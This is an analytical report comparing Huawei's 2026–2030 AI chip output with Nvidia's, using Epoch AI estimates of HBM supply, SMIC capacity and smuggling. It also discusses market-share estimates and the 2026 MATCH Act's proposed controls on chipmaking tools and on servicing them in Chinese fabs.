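Epoch AI gives the number of chips and the total of 880,000 H100-equivalents. The other figures in the last column follow from its method, which divides a chip's rated arithmetic speed by that of Nvidia's H100. An Ascend 950 performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers and an H100 performs 1,979 trillion, so a 950 counts as about half an H100. The 910C has no native support for eight-bit numbers, so Epoch AI compares the chips' speeds on 16-bit numbers instead, which makes a 910C worth about 0.79 of an H100.

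Nvidia's chips total 23 million H100-equivalents, an average of 3.9 per chip, compared with 0.59 for Huawei's Ascend chips. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and each is nearly seven times as powerful on average, so its total computing power is roughly 25 times Huawei's. Huawei's share reaches only 6% even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

The inputs vary in quality. The number of 950PRs is Huawei's reported shipment plan, the stockpile is what remains after subtracting Huawei's probable past use, and the smuggling figures are speculative. The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. This agrees with Epoch AI's total but gives it only limited support, because half of that total also comes from a report of Huawei's plans.

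The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM now look doubtful. In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume yet. Huawei sells accelerators with own-brand HBM but has not named the supplier. If all 240,000 chips were delayed until 2027, Huawei's 2026 output would be 1.26 million chips, equivalent to about 760,000 H100s, or 3.3% of Nvidia's output. The delay would hardly change the comparison with Nvidia, but it would mean that every Ascend with HBM had used foreign memory.

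Comparisons of rated speed also overstate how well Huawei's chips perform relative to Nvidia's. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 comparison for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that a 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100. Epoch AI thinks the gap in actual use is wider than its figures suggest, because Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's.

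### The gap with Chinese memory alone

Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026, so it also modelled what Huawei could produce with Chinese HBM alone. A company's output of computing power equals the gigabytes of HBM it can use multiplied by the computing power it pairs with each gigabyte. Nvidia's lead over Huawei in total computing power is therefore its lead in usable HBM multiplied by its lead in computing power per gigabyte.

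| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | Nearly 200 times | About 100 times |
| Memory bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

The 2026 gap is consistent with the chip counts, since Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents are about 190 times the 120,000 Huawei can make with Chinese HBM. By 2028, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM is forecast to rise to just under 1 million H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to almost 100 million. Huawei's output grows faster, but it starts so low that it is still around 1% of Nvidia's.

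A shortage of memory accounts for most of the gap in 2026. By 2028 Chinese manufacturers should be producing much more HBM at better yields, while Nvidia moves to chips that perform far more operations per gigabyte of memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's main chip that year, the Rubin Ultra, to perform 38,000 trillion four-bit operations a second with 256 gigabytes of memory. Huawei's Ascend 960 would perform about 4,000 trillion with 288 gigabytes. An extra gigabyte would therefore add much less computing power for Huawei than for Nvidia, and slow chips would become nearly as large a handicap for China as scarce memory.

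The difference in speed comes partly from manufacturing. TSMC's process for Nvidia's 2026 Rubin chip fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, roughly twice as many as SMIC's N+3 process. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep that lead through 2030, because SMIC cannot get EUV scanners and will probably remain at processes equivalent to 5 to 7 nm.

The 2028 estimate is less certain because it depends on how much memory Nvidia puts in each chip. Early reports said the Rubin Ultra would have a terabyte, while more recent ones mention as little as 192 gigabytes. If Nvidia used 512 gigabytes per chip at the same speed, the same supply of HBM would equip half as many chips, and Nvidia's lead would shrink from about 100 times to about 50. The lead stays above 20 times across Epoch AI's range of assumptions.

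Huawei could also pair less memory with each unit of computing power, but it would then need more logic silicon from SMIC. SMIC currently has the spare capacity. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s in the 2026 estimate contain two dies each, and a wafer holds about 140 dies of that size. If 45% of the dies work and a fifth of the packages fail, SMIC needs about 3,500 wafers a month to make them. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimate that it will be able to process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and finer by the end of 2026.

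### CXMT's slow start in HBM

The domestic forecast depends mostly on CXMT. Epoch AI took CXMT's capacity from SemiAnalysis, whose latest figures are in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026). Epoch AI then made its own assumptions about how much of CXMT's HBM Huawei would get as other Chinese designers compete for it.

| End of year | All DRAM wafers a month | HBM wafers a month | HBM share | Huawei's part of the HBM |
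|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% | |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% | 75% |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% | 70% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% | 65% |

Epoch AI also assumes that XMC, a smaller manufacturer, makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. It assumes that Nvidia gets 52% of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44% in 2027 and 2028.

These capacities are year-end figures, and a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished accelerator. A wafer that CXMT starts in August 2026 therefore adds nothing to that year's output. Because of these two effects, Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is a quarter of what a steady 30,000 wafers a month would give.

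CXMT also loses most of the HBM it starts. Wang and colleagues assume that 35% of the memory dies work and that 70% of the output survives stacking and packaging, for an overall yield of about 25%. They believe CXMT still struggles to produce eight-layer HBM3 steadily and that twelve layers are harder still. Mujtaba reported in *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* that CXMT had postponed HBM3 to the second half of 2026. Wang and colleagues say CXMT may skip HBM3 and go straight to the faster HBM3E.

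CXMT has little commercial reason to expand HBM production quickly. A wafer of ordinary DRAM yields more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and the worldwide shortage made ordinary DRAM so profitable that CXMT's operating margin reached 70% in the first quarter of 2026. The prospectus for its Shanghai stock listing allocates 29.5 billion yuan to other projects and does not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues still forecast a rapid increase because they expect the government to push CXMT towards HBM.

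The forecast could be too low. Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026) reported that CXMT was moving about 60,000 wafers a month to HBM3, twice SemiAnalysis's figure. Mass production was planned for the end of 2026, so most of the extra chips would appear in 2027. SemiAnalysis has also raised its forecast for CXMT's total capacity. In September 2025 it expected 490,000 wafers a month in 2030, but nine months later it expected 500,000 by the end of 2028. CXMT can therefore build DRAM lines faster than outsiders predicted, though it has yet to show the same speed in HBM.

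### Large-scale smuggling and the best case for 2030

Smuggled memory would raise Huawei's output considerably but still leave it far behind Nvidia's. Epoch AI calculated that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it received from Chinese manufacturers, its output would rise from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million, or 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

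Some Chinese companies still seem to obtain smaller amounts of HBM3 through foreign offices or partners in third countries, according to Wang and colleagues. Some intermediaries ship it inside partly assembled modules that customs officials do not treat as finished accelerators. The buyers then remove the memory and package it with Chinese processors. HBM is scarce everywhere, so the three big manufacturers have even less reason to risk breaking the rules for Chinese customers.

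For 2030, Epoch AI tested a case very favourable to China, in which Chinese companies have capacity for 2 million DRAM wafers a month. The research firm Citrini forecasts 1.41 million, according to Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI assumed that 30% of the 2 million, or 600,000 wafers a month, would go to HBM. That is 18 times the 33,000 it expects from CXMT and XMC at the end of 2026.

On these assumptions, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, about 14 to 20 times its 2026 output. That would be less than Nvidia's output in 2026 and 12 to 18% of Nvidia's expected output in 2028. The calculation is rough because Huawei has not published specifications for the Ascend 980, the chip it would be making. Epoch AI assumed that the 980 would have 384 gigabytes of memory and be eight times as fast as the 950.

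China could remain far behind and still gain much more computing power. For Chinese AI companies that want to train a particular model or serve a particular number of users, the absolute increase may matter more than China's output relative to Nvidia's.

### How Huawei adapts its chips

Huawei designed the Ascend 950 around what SMIC and CXMT can make. Its smaller logic dies raise SMIC's yield but fit fewer arithmetic units, so the chip has a lower rated speed than its predecessor. McGuire takes this as a possible sign that TSMC made nearly all the dies for the 910B and 910C, and SMIC few or none. Huawei's desire for a better yield could explain the smaller dies equally well.

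The two versions of the 950 divide the work of running an AI model. In the first stage, called prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once. The chip does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data it fetches, so slow memory has a limited effect on speed. In the second stage, called decode, the model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The chip reads the model's weights again for each token, so memory bandwidth usually limits the speed.

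Huawei sells the 950PR for prefill. It has 128 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second, half that of the 910C. Epoch AI thinks the memory resembles LPDDR, the low-power type used in phones, which CXMT already makes in large quantities. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory modules sit too far from the logic dies to be HBM. The 950DT uses the same logic dies with HBM and has a bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second.

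The 950DT may compete with Nvidia on price for some work. Epoch AI assumes that it costs about $20,000, compared with $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, though Huawei has not confirmed the 950DT's price. At those prices, the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar.

### Connecting thousands of chips

Huawei also tries to make up for slow chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend chips, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in the fourth quarter of 2026, will link 8,192. An Atlas 960 version with 15,488 chips is due a year later, according to Converge Digest.

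In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can exchange data at full speed at once. Huawei cannot build such a network for thousands of chips, so data between distant Ascend chips must pass through shared links that may be congested. Huawei advertises how fast each chip can send data into the network but has not published how much data the network can carry from one half to the other, so outsiders cannot judge how well the system works on demanding tasks.

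Huawei's large systems are better suited to models made up of many "experts", only a few of which process each token. Many recent models work this way. Huawei can spread the experts over many chips, and because the messages between them are tiny, the limited capacity of each link matters less. But software has to keep most of the traffic local, and Huawei's software is weak. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. Chinese labs with no alternative will probably help Huawei find and fix such problems over time.

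Chip production limits how many large AI systems Huawei can build. TrendForce reported that Huawei has announced a SuperCluster of more than 500,000 Ascend chips. Converge Digest gives its speed as 524 exaflops, which corresponds to 64 SuperPoDs. One such cluster would use about half of all the Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. McGuire calculates that even with very high production Huawei could build only about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, while Nvidia built nearly 300,000 comparable racks. Comparing the number of systems exaggerates Nvidia's lead because a SuperPoD contains 114 times as many chips as a rack. By number of chips, the lead in his example is a little over four to one.

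### A faster roadmap and stacked logic

In September 2026 Huawei split its next-generation Ascend 960 into two versions and moved the release of the training version forward by three quarters, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026). This version, the 960DT, is now due in the first quarter of 2027 with 288 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 9.6 terabytes a second, ServerNews reported in *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026).

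If Huawei keeps to the new date for the 960, some comparisons for 2027 will be too pessimistic about its chips. Epoch AI and McGuire both expected Nvidia's best chip to be about 17 times as fast as Huawei's best that year, because they thought the 960 would not arrive until the end of it. If the 960 is twice as fast as the 950, the ratio would fall to about 9.

The earlier launch helps total output much less. A 960DT needs three times as much memory as the 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT that Epoch AI assumes for 2026, but is only about twice as fast. With a fixed supply of HBM, switching from that version of the 950DT to the 960DT would reduce Huawei's total computing power by about a third.

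Huawei's longer-term plan is LogicFolding, which stacks two layers of logic and joins them with dense copper connections. Stacking fits more transistors into the same area without finer lithography and shortens some of the wires between them. Huawei first used the method in its 2026 phone processor, for which it reports 54% more transistors per square millimetre. It plans to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip in 2030. By 2031 it hopes to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process using DUV scanners, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Huawei* (2026).

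Accelerators are much harder to stack than phone chips. At a defect density where 70% of 137 mm² phone dies work, only about 12% of 800 mm² accelerator dies would. If the dies were stacked untested, about half of two-layer phone stacks would have two good dies, compared with fewer than 2% of two-layer accelerator stacks. Testing and discarding bad dies before stacking would avoid some waste, but each accelerator stack would still use much more wafer area than a phone stack. An accelerator also gives off hundreds of watts of heat, compared with about 10 for a phone chip.

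China can still buy most of the equipment for bonding wafers or dies. Epoch AI found no export controls on the main machines, including those made by the Dutch company Besi. Besi made 45% of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. These purchases may be for many products, but they are consistent with Huawei's choice of a method that relies more on packaging than on lithography.

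Nvidia will probably stack logic before Huawei does. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's Feynman chip in 2028, with two layers made on a 1.6 nm process. Huawei would then start using the technique in 2030, two years after Nvidia and with coarser transistors.

### How the 2025 forecasts turned out

Most published forecasts for 2025 were too low. That June, the US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips, while people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000 from Huawei alone. McGuire used 400,000 as his middle estimate and 800,000 as a deliberately aggressive one. Patel and colleagues forecast 805,000.

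The research firm IDC later counted about 812,000 Huawei accelerators shipped in China in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). That matched the aggressive case for the year, largely because of the dies from TSMC and the memory from Samsung. The error doesn't change McGuire's conclusion, because even with 800,000 chips, he put Huawei at only about 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025, falling to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

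Patel and colleagues' forecast for 2026 was less accurate. They predicted that Huawei would make fewer Ascends than in 2025 because there would be enough Chinese memory for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI's production figure is at least five times as high, but its estimate that Chinese HBM can equip 240,000 chips is close to theirs. The similarity is partly a coincidence, since a 910C needs more memory than the version of the 950DT in Epoch AI's model.

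Other memory accounts for almost all of the difference. Patel and colleagues expected the foreign stockpile to be gone by the end of 2025 and excluded smuggling from their forecast. They also dismissed LPDDR as unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei built the 950PR for the one stage where slower memory is tolerable. They correctly predicted that HBM would be scarce but underestimated how far Huawei could change its products to use less of it.

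### Cambricon and the other designers

Huawei accounted for about half of the 1.65 million accelerators that Chinese companies shipped in 2025, by IDC's count. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head shipped about 265,000, while Baidu's Kunlunxin and the independent designer Cambricon shipped around 116,000 each. Hygon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX had smaller shares.

These companies account for a smaller share of China's AI computing power than of its AI chips. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei produces about 80% of the computing power, which would make China's total output 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, a little under 5% of Nvidia's. If the other designers' chips were as fast as Huawei's and again made up half of the total, China's output would be about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or 8% of Nvidia's.

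Cambricon and its rivals need the same scarce inputs. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's own fabs to free up capacity at SMIC for Cambricon, whose chips are popular with ByteDance. More logic dies would help only if Cambricon could also get HBM, and Huawei cannot use any stack that Cambricon buys from CXMT.

### Why the market figures seem to clash

Estimates of companies' shares of China's AI chip market often give the impression that Huawei has caught up with Nvidia. *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that the company had about 95% of the market before the controls. The bank Bernstein expects Nvidia's share to fall from about 40% in 2025 to 8% in 2026, according to MarketScale's *Nvidia's China AI chip share is forecast to collapse*. Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (2026) reports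 that TrendForce expects all foreign suppliers together to have 21%. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) counts Chinese companies' shipments instead.

| Estimate | What it measures | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | Accelerators shipped in China | Nvidia 55%, Huawei 20%, other Chinese firms 21%, AMD 4% | |
| TrendForce | China's AI server market | Foreign firms 34%, Chinese suppliers 46%, internet companies' own chips 20% | 21%, 56% and 23% |
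| Bernstein | China's AI chip market, probably by revenue | Nvidia and Huawei about 40% each | Nvidia 8%, Huawei 50% |
| DIGITIMES | High-end accelerators from Chinese firms | About 0.9 million | 2.1 million |
| Epoch AI | Computing power produced | | Huawei under 4% of Nvidia |

The first three rows cover sales inside China, while Epoch AI compares Huawei with Nvidia's worldwide output. Huawei's share of the Chinese market can also rise without any increase in Ascend sales if Nvidia sells less there. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September 2026 that Ascends now outsold Nvidia's chips in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). He relied on Huawei's own data, but the claim is plausible, since Huawei could outsell Nvidia in China and still produce far less computing power than Nvidia does worldwide.

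The estimates also differ in what they count. DIGITIMES's total for 2025 is just over half of IDC's figure for Chinese suppliers, presumably because it leaves out weaker chips. It is harder to explain why Bernstein gives Nvidia a lower share than IDC, which counts units. If Bernstein measures revenue, its figure should be higher because Nvidia's chips usually cost more, so the two estimates must include different sales.

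Some secondary reports confuse the forecasts for Huawei's AI chip sales. The Financial Times reported that these sales would rise by at least 60% in 2026, to about $12 billion. Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* presents the 60% increase as a 60% market share. Aigazine attributes both the $12 billion figure and a 50% market share for Huawei to Bernstein, which implies a market of $24 billion in 2026. But it also reports that Bernstein puts the market at $37 billion in 2025 and $69 billion in 2027, so these numbers cannot all refer to the same market.

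### The forecast of a surplus in 2028

Bernstein also expects China's supply of AI chips to exceed domestic demand by 2028, Zuhair reports in *China's AI Chip Output Is Expected to Far Exceed Domestic Demand*. Huang has used the prospect of Chinese exports to argue that Nvidia should compete in China. But Bernstein's forecast assumes that Huawei and its suppliers will overcome their shortages of factory capacity and HBM, and Epoch AI expects those shortages to hold them back.

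Bernstein's reported figures do not suggest a surplus either. Aigazine puts Chinese production at $16 billion in 2025 and $39 billion in 2027, or 57% of that year's market, roughly matching the 55% that Forkast reports. If production and demand each kept growing at its current annual rate, China would make about $61 billion worth of chips in 2028 but need $94 billion worth. A surplus would require production to more than double in one year or demand to grow much more slowly.

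The signs in late 2026 point to a shortage. Huawei admitted in September that it could not keep up with orders, and it plans to export few chips. McGuire expects the shortage to get worse because demand for computing power grows exponentially, though a downturn in AI spending could prove this forecast wrong. A surplus of only weaker chips seems more plausible than a general one. It could happen if Chinese companies buy these chips to satisfy official preferences but still lack accelerators with enough memory bandwidth for their largest models.

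## The MATCH Act and the dispute over servicing machines in China, 2026

SMIC will need foreign scanners for years, and ASML still maintains the ones in SMIC's fabs. In April 2026, members of both parties in the US Congress introduced the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware), which would ban sales of the most important chipmaking tools to all of China and stop toolmakers from servicing machines in many Chinese fabs. If the Netherlands and Japan did not adopt the same rules, the United States would impose them on ASML and Tokyo Electron directly. By 9 December, the bill was part of the House's final text of the annual defence bill, but it was not yet law.

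### The tools and factories in the April bill

The first text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), came from Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, and ten cosponsors from both parties. Under its main test, officials would put a machine or component under country-wide control if neither China nor another "country of concern", such as Russia or Iran, produced it in high volume and at a quality comparable to the market leader's. They would have 60 days after the bill became law to draw up the list of controlled items.

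The list would have to include every tool that already needs an American licence for all of China. It would also include four groups of machines whatever their performance: DUV immersion scanners, deposition and etching machines for the vertical wires in HBM, cryogenic etching machines (which work at very low temperatures), and machines that deposit cobalt.

The biggest change for ASML is that the bill would keep every immersion scanner, including the older models ASML can still sell, out of every Chinese-owned fab. The entry on vertical wires may matter more to Tokyo Electron, because Chinese memory makers can still buy Japanese machines for that step. The bill does not name dry scanners, but its general test could cover them because China's own are still far behind ASML's.

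A second, broader ban would prevent particular factories, called "covered facilities" in the bill, from receiving any item subject to American law, including ordinary machines and spare parts. A factory counts if it makes advanced chips in China, or if SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei or Hua Hong owns or has ever owned it. The ban would also cover factories that manufacture at those companies' direction, and those of Chinese toolmakers and of partners in joint ventures or research agreements. An old SMIC fab making simple chips would therefore face the same ban as the company's 7 nm lines.

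Accounts of the bill differ on which firms it names. ChinaTalk lists only SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, while the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026) also lists Huawei and Hua Hong. The House text supports the longer list. It names Huawei and Hua Hong directly and covers the other three by citing an earlier defence law. An opening statement also names ten Chinese equipment companies, including Naura, AMEC and SMEE, but it only expresses the view of Congress.

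The definition seems too broad in covering factories linked to the five companies wherever they are. Read literally, it would include the TSMC fabs in Taiwan that made Huawei's chips until 2020. The sponsors almost certainly did not intend to stop anyone from servicing those fabs.

The bill exempts fabs that already exist in China when it becomes law, provided the owner and its ultimate parent are headquartered outside the countries of concern. Samsung's plant in Xi'an and SK Hynix's in Wuxi would qualify.

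### What counts as servicing

The bill defines servicing broadly to include installation, calibration, repair, testing, software updates, training, process adjustments and advice on good maintenance, whether in person or remote. The country-wide ban includes servicing the listed tools, and the ban on covered facilities includes servicing everything inside them.

The table compares ASML's position in 2026 with what the April bill would require if the Dutch government kept its present rules.

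| ASML's work in China | In 2026 | Under the April bill |
|---|---|---|
| Selling an NXT:1980i to a low-risk Chinese fab | Possible with a Dutch licence | Denied |
| Selling an immersion scanner with an overlay above 2.40 nm | No Dutch licence needed | Denied |
| Repairing an immersion scanner in an independent Chinese fab that makes car chips | Allowed | Denied |
| Repairing a dry scanner in any SMIC fab | Allowed | Denied |
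| Repairing a scanner in Samsung's Xi'an plant | Allowed | Allowed |

### 150 days for the allies

The bill would require American officials to begin talks with supplier countries as soon as it became law. After 150 days, they would have to either certify to Congress that every supplier country had adopted matching controls or give it a list of those that had not. They would then have to write rules applying American law to each listed country's toolmakers.

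The Foreign Direct Product Rule already provides the legal means. If the Netherlands or Japan did not comply, the bill would in effect end that country's exemption from the rule. It would also let officials act indirectly by restricting how a foreign toolmaker may use the American components it buys.

The deadline applies to any friendly country that makes listed equipment or components for it, so it could also cover Germany and South Korea. Officials could extend it once, by up to 90 days, if allies were taking concrete steps to comply. If the president signed the law on 31 December 2026, the 150 days would end on 30 May 2027, or as late as 28 August with an extension.

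Chinese fabs would presumably use this time to stockpile, as they have before every earlier rule. ASML deploys about 130 immersion scanners in a typical year, or 53 in 150 days. Even if all 53 went to China, they would add only about 15% to the estimated 350 already there. A stockpile of spare parts would probably help the fabs more. Under the bill, officials must show that they have taken steps against stockpiling, but only if they ask for the extension.

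Officials could lift the American controls if an ally later adopted matching ones, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its rules. The April text would expire after five years, so ChinaTalk's description of the bill as carving controls "into stone" is too strong for that version.

### How the versions treat servicing

Senators Pete Ricketts, Andy Kim, Jim Risch and Chuck Schumer introduced the Senate version of the MATCH Act, *S. 4281*, on 13 April 2026. ChinaTalk considers the House and Senate versions identical in substance but says the Senate's puts more emphasis on "positive incentives" for allies. However, @lithos_graphein, the pseudonymous lithography engineer, attributes the ban on servicing specifically to the Senate version.

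The engineer and ChinaTalk may have compared different drafts. The House bill Baumgartner introduced in April required officials to refuse every application to service machines in covered facilities. A substitute text of 20 April from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), written for its Foreign Affairs Committee, asked less of allies. It sought a "presumption of denial" for exports to what it now called key facilities, but only a licence requirement for servicing, with no instruction to refuse. The engineer's distinction fits the substitute, while ChinaTalk's description fits the bill as introduced.

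Under a policy of denial, ASML would have to stop servicing the scanners. Under a licence requirement alone, a government could approve basic maintenance from year to year and refuse anything that improved a machine, much as BIS now does for the Korean plants in China. That would be close to present Dutch practice, which rules out most upgrades.

### Into the defence bill

Few bills on export controls pass by themselves, so their sponsors often try to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress passes every year to set defence policy. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that lawmakers moved in July 2026 to add the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to the defence bill. The House passed its version, worth about $1.15 trillion, on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved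 2027 NDAA* (2026). The MATCH Act was attached to the Senate's version in late November, but negotiators still had to agree on a common text.

Reports from early December seem to contradict each other because the situation changed within a day. On the morning of 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) quoted Democratic senator Ruben Gallego as saying that the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027. That evening the U.S. House of Representatives released the final text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The text includes the MATCH Act and both AI chip bills, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

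Politics had shifted in the bills' favour the week before, when senators at a hearing questioned Nvidia's chief executive about chips that had reached China. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, led the hearing and had approved the three bills shortly before it. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had kept a similar chip measure out of the defence bill.

As of 9 December 2026, Congress had not passed the bill. The House Rules Committee was due to take it up that day, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), and the full House could vote the same week. The Senate would then have to approve it, and President Trump would have to sign it. Gallego's forecast now looks unlikely to come true, though a dispute over government funding could still delay the vote.

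According to a news agency report in 부산일보, *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026), the December text keeps the April bill's ban on immersion scanners, the 150-day deadline for new rules, the extension to allies that do not follow, and the exemption for existing foreign-owned fabs. Unlike the April bill, it also names advanced machines for hybrid bonding and thermocompression bonding, which join chips or layers of chips.

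The addition could greatly affect Chinese HBM makers and Huawei's plan to stack logic dies. It would also affect the Dutch company Besi, which does much of its business in China.

The text is weaker in other respects. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who had endorsed the bill in April, told Reuters that negotiators had softened the limits on tools. The text keeps the pressure on allies to stop servicing machines in Chinese fabs, according to a South China Morning Post report summarised by Techkoll. Neither report specifies whether officials would have to refuse every service licence or could grant some.

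### Would the scanners fail within a year?

The strongest claim for a servicing ban is that Chinese fabs could not keep their foreign machines running without foreign servicing. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff in the fabs to calibrate machines and replace worn parts. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect all the machines in China's most advanced fabs to stop working within a year if servicing ended. ChinaTalk does not expect production to halt that quickly, but thinks losing the scanners could stop advanced chipmaking in China for some years.

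Most of the people who do this work would stay. Both toolmakers hire Chinese engineers locally, and toolmakers often use subcontractors, which in China would be Chinese companies. The fabs could hire them, probably at higher pay. The fabs would find it harder to replace the specialists ASML sends from abroad and the vendor's software keys, which some repairs require.

Parts, such as lasers, are a bigger problem than labour. A DUV scanner gets its light from an excimer laser, which eventually wears out. The usual suppliers are Cymer, which ASML owns, and Gigaphoton of Japan. According to ChinaTalk, the bill is too vague to settle whether they could keep delivering if ASML had to leave. The April text is clearer than ChinaTalk suggests for covered facilities, because it bars any item subject to American law and treats components like machines. It is much less certain how strictly the United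 States would enforce this against a Japanese laser maker.

| What a scanner needs | Who provides it now | What China could use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Routine maintenance | ASML's local engineers and subcontractors | The same people, working for fabs or Chinese service firms |
| Specialised calibration | ASML's visiting engineers and software keys | Little at first |
| Lasers | Cymer, Gigaphoton | Beijing RSLaser, of uncertain quality |
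| Stages, sensors and smaller optical parts | ASML and unauthorised vendors | More parts from those vendors, some made from leaked designs |
| Main lenses | Carl Zeiss | Lenses from scanners taken out of use |

A Chinese laser would have to hold its wavelength within a very narrow band, or the printed lines would blur. Fabs could also strip some scanners for parts to keep others working. That would shrink the fleet every year, but using up 350 machines would take a long time.

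SMIC's N+3 process is some evidence against the one-year claim for etching, deposition and inspection machines. N+3 needs more of all three steps than SMIC's earlier processes, yet SMIC introduced it three years after American toolmakers were barred from servicing advanced Chinese fabs without a licence. Either SMIC kept its American machines running by other means, or it replaced them. The evidence is weaker for scanners, which are more complex and have no Chinese replacement yet.

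Making AI chips also takes only a small part of the fleet. SMIC needs about 3,500 wafers a month for the Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026. If each wafer went through an immersion scanner 85 times, the number of masks Samsung expected for a whole 7 nm chip without EUV, that would be about 10,000 passes a day. An ASML scanner in good condition can make about 7,100 passes a day, so two would be enough. If poor maintenance cut each scanner's output by 80%, SMIC would need seven. By the same calculation, the 30,000 HBM wafers a month that SemiAnalysis expects from CXMT by the end of 2026 would take 12 scanners in good condition, or 60 if output fell by 80%.

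These numbers leave out the loss of accuracy. A scanner that has drifted out of alignment may still run but ruin many dies. If the defect density rose from 0.2 to 0.4 per square centimetre, the yield of the Ascend 950's 400 mm² die would fall from 45% to 20%, and SMIC would need more than twice as many wafers. Even then, it would need only about 16 badly maintained scanners.

A servicing ban would therefore probably raise costs and reduce China's total output of advanced chips within a year or two, but it would not stop accelerator production if Beijing prioritized it. Makers of phone chips and ordinary memory would lose their scanners first. The ban would matter more to Huawei later, when it wanted to expand and the fabs had used up their spare machines and parts. This assumes that the fabs could keep at least some scanners accurate enough for 7 nm without ASML's help, which nobody outside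 ASML can judge with much confidence.

### What abandoned scanners could teach China

@lithos_graphein argues nearly the opposite, that a servicing ban would give China the technology it has failed to develop, because ASML would have to leave behind about 350 scanners worth more than $25 billion. The engineer says ASML's Chinese rival Aishengna could then service the machines, take them apart and copy them piece by piece, and compares this to flying 350 stealth bombers into China and leaving them there.

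The engineer considers the machines' data, which even the fabs cannot see, more valuable than their parts. A Chinese toolmaker with data from the whole fleet could use it to improve its designs, as ASML does, and the engineer thinks it could then build the banned scanners itself.

Engineers on the EUV project in Shenzhen already take scanner components apart, while ASML still services the machines in the fabs. A fab that lets a competitor open a working scanner today risks losing ASML's support. A servicing ban would remove that deterrent by ending the support anyway.

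But it is easier to learn from a machine how it was built than how to build another one. The Shenzhen project's trouble with optics suggests that measuring a Zeiss lens does not teach a company to polish one as accurately. The data may also be harder to use than the engineer suggests. If even the fabs cannot read it now, a Chinese company would have to get past ASML's protections and then work out what the measurements mean without knowing how ASML uses them.

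The two predictions are also partly at odds. If most scanners failed within a year, they would produce little new data, though engineers could still take them apart. If they kept running for many years, China would have plenty of time to learn from them, but the ban would have failed in its immediate purpose. The most likely result is in between, with a shrinking fleet and some useful lessons for Aishengna. The AI Futures Project forecasts that China will need until the 2030s to make 7 nm chips at scale on its own scanners. The abandoned machines might bring this forward by a few years, which is a real harm from the ban but well short of the "irreversible catastrophe" the engineer predicts.

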